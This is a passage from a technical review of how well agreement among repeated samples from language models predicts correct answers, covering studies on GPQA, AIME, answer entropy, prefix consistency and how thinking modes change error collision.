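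| Model | GPQA self-consistency | GPQA majority right | GPQA Spearman | AIME self-consistency | AIME majority right | AIME Spearman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nano | 76% | 40% | 0.21 | 39% | 23% | 0.47 |
| Mini, compared with nano | 83% | 51% | 0.30 | 51% | 32% | 0.59 |
| Mini, no chain of thought | 80% | 52% | 0.26 | 58% | 36% | 0.55 |
| Mini, chain of thought | 79% | 58% | 0.38 | 61% | 44% | 0.58 |
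| Mini, compared with GPT-4.1 | 82% | 52% | 0.35 | 46% | 24% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 0.20 | 46% | 17% | 0.31 |

All 12 correlations are positive, and none is likely to be due to chance. They also look weaker than they are. Because a majority answer is simply right or wrong, even a perfect signal can't reach a Spearman correlation of 1. If a share $p$ of majority answers is right and few questions tie on self-consistency, then

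$$\rho \approx \sqrt{3p(1-p)}\,(2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1).$$

A perfect signal would have a correlation of 0.87 if half the answers were right, and 0.65 if 17% were. By this formula, the lowest correlation in the table (GPT-4.1 on GPQA) corresponds to an AUROC of 0.62 and the highest (mini on AIME) to 0.87. Ties make the true values slightly lower. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's public data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* and found AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.85. Ding's description of the signal as "positive but weak" therefore fits GPQA better than AIME.

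### Why the most consistent model had the weakest link

In 77% of GPQA cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The next table compares these high-agreement cases with the rest. The column for the rest is calculated from Ding's rounded percentages, so it could be off by a few points.

| Model on GPQA | Cases with at least 80% agreement | Right in those cases | Right in the rest | Right overall |
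| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nano | 50% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Mini | 62% | 64% | 32% | 52% |
| Mini, chain of thought | 59% | 72% | 38% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 52% | 35% | 48% |

Accepting only the high-agreement answers would raise accuracy from 52% to 64% with mini, but only from 48% to 52% with GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's agreement with itself was near the maximum on most questions, so it varied too little to separate right answers from wrong ones well. Yet GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than mini. Ding suggests that post-training, such as training on human preferences, may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. Nakkiran and colleagues found that such training worsened calibration in another family of models, but Ding did not test this explanation for GPT-4.1.

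The ceiling can't explain the AIME result, because GPT-4.1 and mini had the same average self-consistency there, 46%, but GPT-4.1's correlation was 0.31 and mini's was 0.52. Some of the gap comes from GPT-4.1's lower accuracy, which limits how high its correlation can go. But by the formula above, GPT-4.1's AUROC is also lower, at about 0.74 compared with 0.85 for mini.

On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who ran the question, meaning that at least 80% of samples agreed and no more than 30% were right. An average of 2.5 students ran each question, so "every student" may sometimes mean only one or two. Ding notes that a few GPQA questions appear to be ambiguous or have the wrong reference answer, which would make some right answers look like confident errors.

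The students didn't record which versions of the models they used, so Ding compared mini and GPT-4.1 again using known versions from April 2025, with 20 samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent (89% against 82%), though both models were right 48% of the time. Its consistency was again less correlated with correctness (0.35 against 0.41), but that gap is weak evidence with only 48 questions. The evidence that GPT-4.1 is more consistent without being more accurate is therefore stronger than the evidence that its agreement predicts correctness less well. None of these models has a thinking mode, and all are old.

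### Chain of thought and the order of the options

Chain-of-thought prompting raised mini's share of correct samples by 6.7 percentage points on GPQA and 6.9 on AIME. Its effect on the correlation between mini's agreement with itself and correctness was less certain. That correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.38 on GPQA, with a 95% confidence interval for the change of −0.03 to 0.27, and barely changed on AIME.

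Some of the agreement on GPQA may come from the position of the options rather than their content. Ding put 48 questions to mini and GPT-4.1 in their original order and in two random orders, with 50 samples each time. Mini's majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. Repeatedly sampling one prompt can't reveal such a bias because the options stay in the same order.

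Mini's accuracy also fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. Avoiding D doesn't explain these drops, since the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters before shuffling too. Mini's confidence intervals overlap, so some of its drop may be chance.

### Do other models make the same mistakes?

In an exploratory check, Ding sampled three of Anthropic's models ten times on each of 48 GPQA questions. The correlation between self-consistency and correctness was 0.29 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.74 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.44 for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus, the strongest tier, was again the most consistent, with at least 80% agreement on 88% of questions. Opus was right on 58% of all 48 questions and Sonnet on 63%, a difference of about two questions. Ding couldn't control the temperature or turn off the models' internal reasoning, so these results only loosely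 support the GPT-4.1 result.

Models from different companies also shared wrong answers. GPT-4.1 and Haiku missed 15 of the same questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. GPT-4.1 matched Sonnet on ten of 14 shared errors and Opus on six of 12. Given how often each model picks each wrong option, chance would produce matches on 27% to 38% of shared errors. The match rate is statistically significantly above chance for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. All four models missed the same six of the 46 questions they had in common. On one of these, the reference answer is B and every model chose D, which could be a shared misconception or a mistake in the answer key.

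A second model can still be a useful check. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) tested small open models on MMLU. Self-consistency over 100 samples had an AUROC of only 0.65 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.70 for Mistral 7B. For Mistral, counting how many of two models from other families agreed with its answer raised this to 0.82. The benefit depended on the models, however. For Qwen, a typical pair of other models was not significantly better than its own samples, and for Phi-3 mini, other models gave no improvement.

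### Self-consistency against stated confidence

Asking a model to state its confidence takes less compute than repeated sampling. Ding compared three measures of confidence on 50 GPQA questions with mini. The correlation with correctness was 0.31 for self-consistency, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability the model assigned to its answer being true. The intervals overlap heavily, and mini gave a readable confidence on only 39 of the 50 questions.

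Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, made a much larger comparison, with three open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) on 17 tasks. Stated confidence here is the average over the samples that gave the majority answer. These are AUROCs for five of the tasks, averaged over the models:

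| Task | Self-consistency, 2 samples | Self-consistency, 8 samples | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Both combined, 2 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME | 0.826 | 0.900 | 0.817 | 0.895 |
| Engineering | 0.746 | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.865 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.663 | 0.754 | 0.808 | 0.803 |
| GSM8K | 0.633 | 0.707 | 0.775 | 0.777 |
| Law | 0.614 | 0.668 | 0.594 | 0.654 |

Across all the tasks in each field, stated confidence predicted correctness slightly better than self-consistency did with the same number of samples. Averaging the two signals over two samples worked better, on average, than using either one alone with eight. The AIME figures are rough because they come from only 60 problems.

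### Answer entropy

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, report AUROCs of up to 0.96 from only five samples. They measure the entropy of the answers,

$$H = -\sum_a p(a) \ln p(a),$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of samples that give answer $a$. Five matching answers have an entropy of 0, a four-to-one split has 0.50, and five different answers have 1.61. The team drew samples at a temperature of 0.7 from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model got 50 questions from GSM8K, 50 from MMLU and 30 instructions with a rule to follow, such as writing a sentence about the weather without any digits.

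The AUROC for predicting correctness from a model's agreement with itself ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Sonnet. The majority answer was wrong 9.5% of the time when all five samples agreed and 61.6% of the time when they didn't. Disagreement was therefore a strong warning sign, but all five samples agreed in 40 of the 101 errors.

The AUROC of 0.96 is for the instruction-following tasks alone, and it is weak evidence that agreement can replace an answer key. On those tasks, the entropy is calculated from the verdicts of a program that checks whether each output obeyed the rule, and anyone who has that program can find the errors directly. The AUROC was 0.68 on GSM8K and 0.66 on MMLU, no better than Ding's results.

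### The consistency hypothesis

Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turned the assumption behind all these methods into three statements that one can test:

- A right answer is more similar to the other right answers than a wrong answer is.
- Right answers are more similar to one another than wrong answers are to one another.
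- A right answer is more similar to all the other answers, right or wrong, than a wrong answer is.

Only the last can be used without an answer key. The team generated 30 outputs per question, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, and compared most of them by the share of words two outputs have in common. They then split each dataset into groups of questions and counted the groups in which a statistical test supported the statement. The eight datasets cover question answering, summarization and writing database queries. The models, including Granite 13B, Llama 2 70B and Code Llama 34B, are now obsolete.

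All three statements held on average on every dataset. On the question-answering and summarization tasks, the first held partly because of the scoring, which counted an output as right if its wording overlapped enough with the reference. Outputs that resemble the same reference usually resemble each other. Database queries avoid this problem, since a query is right if it returns the right data.

Xiao and colleagues then used each output's average similarity to the others as its confidence score. The best AUROC was 0.85 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage, 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.76 on the database task Spider. Using the average probability of the model's words instead gave 0.75, 0.74 and 0.62. Sampling at a range of temperatures probably helps, because outputs sampled at 1.5 are more likely to be garbled, and garbled outputs are both wrong and unlike the others. The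 team found that the hypothesis held more strongly when they mixed temperatures. It held less strongly for a model fine-tuned on database queries, perhaps because fine-tuning made the wrong outputs more alike.

### Cutting a trace and regenerating the rest

Self-consistency gives the same score to every sample that reaches the majority answer. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, score each sample separately. After the model writes its reasoning and an answer, they keep the first 75% of the reasoning and have the model generate the rest again. If the model reaches the same answer, that answer gets more weight in the vote.

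Each of five open reasoning models, with 9 to 120 billion parameters, reproduced its right answers more often than its wrong ones on all four problem sets tested, one from science and three from mathematics competitions. GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 66% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones on the science problems. On AIME 2025, it reproduced 96% of its right answers and 62% of its wrong ones.

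The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.80, and prefix consistency was the best of six signals in 15 of the 20 combinations. These values aren't comparable with those of Ding or Del and colleagues, because Iwase and colleagues compare right and wrong samples for the same problem. A signal can't score well on this test by separating hard problems from easy ones. Stated confidence scored between 0.44 and 0.61, close to guessing, even though Del and colleagues found it a good predictor across questions. Stated confidence may mostly reflect how hard a question is, and be little help in choosing among several answers to it.

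A within-problem test also has to leave out every problem where the samples were all right or all wrong, so it doesn't cover cases where a model never finds the right answer.

When wrong answers are less likely to come back, a right answer can win the vote from a minority. Let $r_C$ and $r_W$ be the rates at which right and wrong answers reappear. If a problem has only two candidate answers, then with enough samples the weighted vote picks the right one whenever

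$$\text{share of right samples} > \frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}.$$

With rates of 66% and 22%, a right answer needs just over 25% of the samples to win the weighted vote, whereas an ordinary vote requires more than half. In practice, the weighted vote mostly saved tokens. It needed a median of 4.6 times fewer, and up to 21 times fewer, to get close to the best accuracy of ordinary voting.

Other attempts to weight votes have done worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tried 280 combinations of confidence-based method, dataset and model, and none beat plain majority voting. Prefix consistency, though, needs a visible reasoning trace that the model can continue, and many commercial models hide theirs.

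### Why the reported strength varies

The number of possible answers explains some of the variation in how well agreement predicts correctness. For every model in Ding's study, the link was stronger on AIME than on GPQA. GPQA questions have only four options, so samples often match by chance, and most of them can give the same tempting wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues estimated how much of the agreement on wrong answers comes from such preferences. For each question in Ding's data, they used the other students' runs to work out which wrong answers the model favoured, then simulated independent samples with those preferences. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the observed agreement in wrong runs on GPQA, but only 59% to 78% on AIME. Allowing the preferences to differ from one student's run to the next was enough to account for the rest. For five newer open models, all run with the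 same protocol, fixed preferences explained nearly all of the agreement on both benchmarks.

Question difficulty also affects AUROC. A benchmark that mixes easy and very hard questions produces a high AUROC, because a model's repeated answers agree on the easy ones and vary on the hard ones. GSM8K has open numerical answers, like AIME, but its AUROC was only 0.71 with eight samples in Del and colleagues' tests. Its questions are easy for these models, so they make few errors, and more samples may not expose the errors that remain.

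Stronger models more often give the same answer in every sample. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), leading models gave the same answer five times out of five on 92% to 97% of questions from the US law school admission test. Their few mistakes were just as consistent, so disagreement could not reveal them. Small models were unanimous on only 35% to 45% of questions in a larger set. A unanimous answer from a leading model was very likely to be right, but so were its answers in general. Reasoning modes may add to the problem, since Althoubi found that they make wrong answers coincide more often.

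The correlation between self-consistency and correctness also depends on how correctness is measured. Ding mainly uses whether the majority answer is right, but also reports correlations with the share of individual samples that are right. On GPQA, switching to the second measure lowers the correlation for nano from 0.21 to 0.12, which is no longer distinguishable from zero, and raises it for mini with chain of thought from 0.38 to 0.54. Chain of thought clearly strengthened the link on GPQA by the second measure, but the gain was borderline by the first. The first measure suits a system that returns the majority answer. The second is partly tied to self-consistency by definition, because the two are equal whenever the majority answer is right.

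### What agreement is still good for

Agreement can reduce computation even where it predicts correctness poorly. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers agree. It used an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, or 60% fewer, and the majority answer was wrong just as often, 60.3% of the time. For mini with chain of thought, it used 82% fewer samples. The rule works because it only has to predict which answer would win the full vote, whether or not that answer is right.

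Deciding which questions need extra effort is harder. Arana and colleagues had models redo their answers with chain-of-thought prompting only when the five samples disagreed. They report that accuracy rose from 80.6% to 92.3%, with 22.5% fewer tokens than redoing every answer. But 92.3% is exactly what would result if every redone answer were right, and they report 100% accuracy when every answer was redone. That is hard to believe for GPT-4o mini, which started at 60% on MMLU, so the gain is best treated as an upper limit.

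Ding also tested routing, in which a cheap model keeps the questions it answers consistently and passes the rest to a more expensive one. On GPQA, the majority answers were right 30% to 36% of the time, depending on how many questions were passed on. Random routing reached at most 34%, and using mini for everything reached 40%. The poor result reflects the choice of models as much as the consistency signal, because the questions with inconsistent answers went to GPT-4.1, which was less accurate than mini in this test. Routing to a more accurate model could give a different result.

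Agreement among a few samples has also failed to identify the problems where a majority vote would help. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that for small models, a majority vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on most of the hard science problems it tested. According to *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), checking agreement among a few samples before deciding whether to vote captured almost none of the possible improvement.

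Agreement works better as one signal among several. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, trained a small program to rank candidate answers by how common each one is, how close its meaning is to the other answers, and how coherent and similar the reasoning behind it is. With Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, a set of questions often about obscure subjects, ranking 18 samples was more accurate than a vote over 99. The right answer was often among the samples without being the most common. But the ranker still needs questions with known answers to train on.

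## Chain-of-thought, code and thinking modes: how the way of reasoning changes the link

Changing how a model reasons can make it more accurate, more consistent or both. It can also change how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones, and this separation can get worse while accuracy improves.

### Explanations before the answer

*Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2025) compares five prompting styles on 11 models, all now obsolete, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and versions of Llama, Mistral and Olmo. The nine datasets cover mathematics word problems, multi-step questions, robot planning and reasoning about relationships. The team drew 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.4 and used three methods to turn them into a confidence score.

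The simplest score is self-consistency. Another subtracts the share of the second most common answer from that of the most common. The third uses the answer entropy $H$ and the number of different answers $k$:

$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln k}$$

One of their illustrations has two questions with ten different answers each. Self-consistency is 50% for both, but the other two scores rank the questions in opposite orders:

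| How the samples divide | Self-consistency | First minus second | Entropy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50%, 49%, and eight answers sharing 1% | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 50%, and nine answers sharing the other 50% | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The choice among the three mattered little in practice. Lyu and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, which compares the confidence with whether the answer was right (lower is better). GPT-4 scored between 0.114 and 0.119 with all three, compared with 0.154 when it stated its confidence in words. Self-consistency worked best for most of the open models. Three to five samples gave much better estimates than one, and the gains usually levelled off after 15 to 20 samples.

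Prompting style made more difference. Under standard prompting, the model gives only an answer. The other four styles have it explain first, by writing out its reasoning (chain of thought), by posing and answering its own sub-questions, by writing a program, or by mixing sub-questions with code. All four improved the Brier score for the GPT models, the two larger Llama models and both versions of Mistral 7B. They did not reliably help Llama 7B or the three versions of Olmo 7B. Llama 7B scored about the same in every style, but Llama 70B scored clearly worse with standard prompting than with the other four. The GPT models were best calibrated when they mixed sub-questions with code, while most open models were best calibrated with plain chain of thought.

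A Brier score can improve without agreement becoming a better guide to which answers are right. Suppose a model reports the same confidence on every question, equal to its accuracy. Its Brier score improves from 0.24 at 60% accuracy to 0.09 at 90%, even though its confidence never helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Explanations also raised accuracy in these experiments, which probably accounts for some of the improvement in Brier score.

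### Solving by program

*Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know* (Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues, 2023) compared having models reason in writing with having them write a Python program for an interpreter to run. It tested two OpenAI models and two sizes of Llama 2 on five datasets, drawing ten samples per question and using self-consistency as the measure of confidence. Code gave a lower calibration error in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, including all ten for the OpenAI models but only five of the ten for Llama 2.

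GSM8K Hard replaces the small numbers in grade-school problems with large ones, so that a robe needs 2,287,720 bolts of blue fiber instead of two. With code, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on these problems rose from 24% to 71%, and its calibration error fell from 0.15 to 0.07. A model that reasons in writing can set up a problem correctly and still get the multiplication wrong, but running code in an interpreter removes such errors. The remaining errors are probably mistakes in setting up the problem, which a model is more likely to repeat than errors in arithmetic.

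Kabra and colleagues used a regression to try to separate calibration from accuracy. For the OpenAI models, reasoning in code still lowered the calibration error by 0.10, while for Llama it had no detectable effect. Each estimate rests on only 20 data points, and the regression treats accuracy as a random effect instead of an ordinary control variable, which may not fully remove accuracy's influence.

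They also noticed that programs for the same problem look alike. Most define the variables, calculate and return a result, so only the calculation varies much. In nearly all settings, whichever style (code or written reasoning) had more similar outputs and less varied answers was also better calibrated. Llama 2 70B became better calibrated in both styles at temperatures below 1, and code was the better calibrated of the two in most of those runs. The sampling temperature therefore partly determined which style was better calibrated for that model.

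### Thinking on and off in the same model

None of these models had a thinking mode, in which the model writes a long chain of reasoning before its reply. Thinking models and ordinary ones usually also differ in training and size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of thinking. Althoubi avoided this problem by testing Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, which can run with thinking on or off using the same weights.

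The study also included two Olmo 3 models trained to reason and two Gemma 3 models that were not. That makes eight models, counting each Qwen3 mode separately. Each answered 1,171 problems eight times at a temperature of 0.6, giving 74,944 samples. Three of the benchmarks are open-ended mathematics (MATH-500 and the AIME and AMC competitions), and two are multiple choice (GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro).

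Switching thinking on or off in the two Qwen3 models compares long reasoning with short reasoning, because the models don't answer immediately even with thinking off. With it off, they still wrote about 1,100 and 1,700 tokens per problem on average, which must include a good deal of working. With it on, they wrote about 5,600 and 7,100.

For a problem with $n$ wrong samples, of which $n_a$ give the particular wrong answer $a$, Althoubi measures error collision as

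$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

This is the share of pairs of wrong samples that match, so a problem needs at least two wrong samples to count. Suppose the right answer is 24 and a model with thinking off gives these eight answers:

24, 24, 24, 30, 30, 18, 20, 27

Five are wrong, and only 30 appears more than once among them, so $C = (2 \times 1)/(5 \times 4) = 0.1$. A vote picks 24, by three samples to two. Now suppose the answers with thinking on are:

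24, 24, 24, 30, 30, 30, 30, 18

Five are still wrong, but $C = (4 \times 3)/(5 \times 4) = 0.6$ and the vote picks 30. Accuracy per sample is the same in both cases.

The table shows the average collision in the real data. The last two columns include only problems on which the model made at least two errors in each mode.

| Benchmark and model size | All eligible problems, off | All eligible problems, on | Shared problems, off | Shared problems, on |
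| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500, 8B | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| MATH-500, 32B | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| AIME, 8B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| AIME, 32B | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC, 8B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| AMC, 32B | 0.16 | 0.59 | too few | too few |
| GPQA Diamond, 8B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| GPQA Diamond, 32B | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
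| MMLU-Pro, 32B | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Collision rose with thinking in all ten comparisons. If thinking had no effect, this would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. That figure somewhat overstates the certainty, because the comparisons share benchmarks and both models come from one family. Individually, only six of the ten differences are clearly distinguishable from zero.

Thinking makes the model more accurate, so the two modes should be compared on the same problems. On MATH-500, the 8B model made at least two errors on 117 problems with thinking off but on only 25 with it on. Those 25 are probably harder than the rest, and hard problems might lead to one common mistake in either mode. Comparing only the 21 problems with at least two errors in both modes rules this out as an explanation for the rise in collision. Across the benchmarks, collision still rose in all nine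 cases with enough shared problems, by a median of 0.12, compared with 0.13 without this restriction.

Thinking can raise collision without making any particular mistake more common. In the invented example, suppose thinking had corrected the 18, the 20 and the 27 but left the two 30s. Collision would have risen from 0.1 to 1, even though 30 was no more common than before. Longer reasoning may mostly remove careless slips, which produce scattered wrong answers, and leave misunderstandings, which tend to produce the same one repeatedly. Althoubi's data can't distinguish this from the possibility that thinking pulls new samples towards the same wrong answer.

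### Why voting did not suffer overall

Relative to the room for improvement, majority voting helped models with thinking about as much as those without it, or more, although one would expect voting to work less well if wrong answers match more often. On MATH-500, going from one sample to a vote over eight raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points for the four models without thinking and 1.1 for the four with it, but the thinking models were already about 96% accurate and had little left to gain. Althoubi divided each gain by the room for improvement and found that voting achieved about a quarter of the possible gain in both groups. On the other four benchmarks combined, the share was 16% with thinking and 9% without.

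This happens because thinking also leaves fewer problems at risk, meaning problems on which fewer than half the samples are right. If most samples are right, the vote is almost certain to be right, however the wrong ones are distributed. Averaged over the ten comparisons, thinking cut the share of problems at risk from 37% to 14%, a factor of 2.7. The reduction was largest on AMC, where the 32B model went from 31% to 5%, and smallest on GPQA Diamond, where the 8B model went from 47% to 34%.

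Voting may still have become less effective on problems where only a minority of samples were right. On these problems, the vote picked the right answer 10% of the time for the thinking models and 14% for the others. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance, since accurate models have few such problems.

Thinking also affected another confidence signal, the probability the model gives to the words of its final answer. Althoubi fitted a formula that combines this probability with five other signals, including agreement, to predict which answers are right. For Qwen3 8B, the answer's log-probability had a positive weight with thinking off (0.13) and a negative one with thinking on (−0.18). So with thinking on and the other signals held fixed, answers with a higher probability were more likely to be wrong. One plausible reason is that a long chain of reasoning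 already determines the answer before the model writes it down. The probability then reflects how strongly the reasoning points to that answer, which can be just as strong when the answer is wrong.

The reversal occurred only in the smaller model. For Qwen3 32B, the weight was negative in both modes, though further from zero with thinking on. These weights come from a combined formula, so they don't show what the probability would predict by itself, and they were reported without error bars.

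### Red herrings in an economics exam

An experiment on economics problems seems to point the other way. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem appeared with and without a red herring (a passage that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer), and with and without a request for an explanation. Each model answered every version five times.

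The red herring lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points on average. The 17 models that reason by default lost 11 points and the five with no reasoning mode lost 14, a difference that could be chance. But the effect on consistency differed between the groups. Akimitsu scores consistency as $(5-a)/5$, where $a$ is the number of times the answer changes over the five runs. The red herring lowered this score by 0.015 in the models that reason by default and raised it by 0.017 in those with no reasoning mode. Akimitsu concludes that the red herring leads a model without a reasoning mode to repeat one wrong answer, while it makes a reasoning model change its answer more often.

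Both effects are very small. Each changed answer lowers the score by 0.2 points, so a rise of 0.017 means about one fewer changed answer in every 12 sets of five runs.

The result does not conflict with Althoubi's because the two measure different things. Error collision compares wrong answers with each other, whereas the exam's consistency score covers all answers. For example, a reasoning model might be right five times out of five on the clean problem, but with the red herring be right three times and give the same wrong answer twice. Its consistency would fall even though its wrong answers match. Akimitsu infers from falling accuracy and rising consistency that the other models repeat their wrong answers, but does not report how often those answers match.

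The studies also make different comparisons. Althoubi compared the same model with thinking on and off, while the exam study compared how much a red herring changed consistency in different models, only five of which had no reasoning mode. Whether reasoning models' errors were already more repeatable without the red herring is a separate question.

Temperature may also explain some of the contrast. Akimitsu set it to zero, which makes most ordinary models nearly repeatable. The setting has no effect on OpenAI's reasoning models and DeepSeek R1, which keep sampling with some randomness. If a red herring makes two answers almost equally likely, a model at zero temperature will tend to give the same one each time, while a model that samples will switch between them. Althoubi used the same temperature in both modes.

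So the two studies are compatible, and Althoubi's is the better evidence on whether thinking makes models repeat their errors. Counting matching wrong answers in the exam data would test Akimitsu's conclusion more directly.

### Checking a thinking answer against a non-thinking one

If two thinking runs tend to make the same mistakes, a run without thinking might be a better check than a second thinking run. In *Thinking with Nothinking Calibration*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had open models answer each question once with thinking and once without. If the answers agreed, the system returned the one from the thinking run. If they differed, the model did another thinking run, this time given both answers.

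In one of their examples, a shopper has $43 and wants to know the highest original price they can afford after a 20% discount and a 7.5% sales tax. In thinking mode, the 32B version of DeepSeek-R1 divided 43 by 1.075, got 39.95 instead of 40, and answered $49.94. Without thinking, it set up the whole calculation at once and correctly answered $50. Given both answers, it chose $50.

Wu and colleagues compared this check with a second thinking run, using the 7B model and averaging over eight repetitions. Both modes gave the same wrong answer on 4.1% of GSM8K questions, while two thinking runs did so on 4.9%. On MATH-500, the figures were 3.7% and 5.2%. (Their formula defines these as shares of the questions on which the answers agreed, but the published counts show that they are shares of all questions.)

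The mixed check therefore let fewer errors through, but it also rejected many more right answers. On MATH-500, a thinking run and a non-thinking run agreed on about 75% of questions, while two thinking runs agreed on about 90%. Per 500 questions, the mixed check accepted about eight fewer wrong answers and about 67 fewer right ones. Among the answers that agreed, 4.9% were wrong with the mixed check and 5.8% with two thinking runs, so on these figures the mixed check isn't clearly better at telling right from wrong. It suits a system that can think again when the answers differ, because rejecting a right answer then only causes a delay.

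Their counts for four sizes of model also show how often the two modes made the same mistake. These come from a single run of each model:

| Model size | GSM8K, same wrong answer | GSM8K, match when both are wrong | MATH-500, same wrong answer | MATH-500, match when both are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 5.5% | 45% | 4.2% | 27% |
| 7B | 3.9% | 49% | 3.6% | 34% |
| 14B | 3.5% | 58% | 3.6% | 38% |
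| 32B | 3.2% | 66% | 5.2% | 55% |

When a model was wrong in both modes, its two answers matched more often with each increase in model size, on both datasets. GPT-5.1 also repeated a larger share of its errors across direct and decomposed answers than weaker models did. Faulty reference answers may account for some of the matches, as they may for GPT-5.1 on CRAG. The percentages are rough because the 32B model was wrong in both modes on only 64 GSM8K questions and 47 MATH-500 questions.

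### What stays the same and what changes

In all of these experiments, changing the interface moved accuracy more predictably than it moved the link between agreement and correctness. The table gives both for the Qwen3 models, with agreement measured over eight samples:

| Benchmark and model size | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on | Agreement AUROC, off | Agreement AUROC, on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
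| MATH-500, 8B | 84% | 96% | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| MATH-500, 32B | 86% | 96% | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond, 8B | 50% | 63% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond, 32B | 57% | 69% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 76% | 83% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| MMLU-Pro, 32B | 81% | 87% | 0.87 | 0.77 |

Agreement predicted correctness much better than chance in every row, but thinking never noticeably strengthened the link and sometimes weakened it. The drop was clearest for the 8B model on MMLU-Pro, where the 95% confidence intervals for the two modes do not overlap.

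The unchanged figures on GPQA Diamond are less reassuring than they look, because a lucky guess limits how well any signal can do on multiple choice. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. If its accuracy is $a$ and a guess succeeds with probability $g$, then $K = (a-g)/(1-g)$. A signal based on the model's own output can't tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so its AUROC is at most

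$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)g}{a}.$$

For Qwen3 32B on GPQA Diamond, where $g$ is one quarter, thinking raised this limit from 0.88 to 0.93 because fewer of the right answers were guesses. Agreement could therefore have become more informative, but its value stayed at 0.77.

Although collision is higher with thinking on, an agreed answer is still more likely to be right, because the model is right more often to begin with. Based on the 32B model's accuracy and collision on GPQA Diamond, the formula for two independent answers implies that an agreed answer is right about 74% of the time with thinking off and 87% with it on, if all questions are equally hard. With the largest possible differences in difficulty, the figures would be 68% and 75%.

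With GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought clearly raised accuracy, but its effect on how well agreement predicted accuracy was less certain. In the economics exam, asking for an explanation raised accuracy by six percentage points and left consistency almost unchanged. Across the exam's four conditions, average accuracy ranged from 44% to 62% while the consistency score stayed between 0.86 and 0.88, so comparing the prompts by consistency would have missed nearly all of the difference in accuracy.

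An agreement threshold therefore can't safely be carried over from one mode to another. Even with the same model weights, seven matching samples out of eight may justify accepting an answer in one mode but not in another. Anyone who changes the prompt or turns on thinking needs to recheck the threshold on questions with known answers.

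## Wrong answers that stay the same

An agreement threshold can't catch an error that the model repeats every time, however carefully someone has checked the threshold.

### Errors that fifteen samples repeat

To study these errors separately, Tan and colleagues asked models trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ, sampling 15 answers to each at a temperature of 0.5. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error only if all 15 samples matched the greedy answer. This is a strict test. If a model gives one wrong answer 80% of the time, the chance that all 15 samples repeat it is only 4%, and at 95% the chance is still below half. Many errors that a user would see repeatedly therefore count as inconsistent.

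The team counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of a bigger model's mistakes, which fits the high share of errors that GPT-5.1 repeated on CRAG. The counts don't show whether large models keep the small models' self-consistent errors or make new ones.

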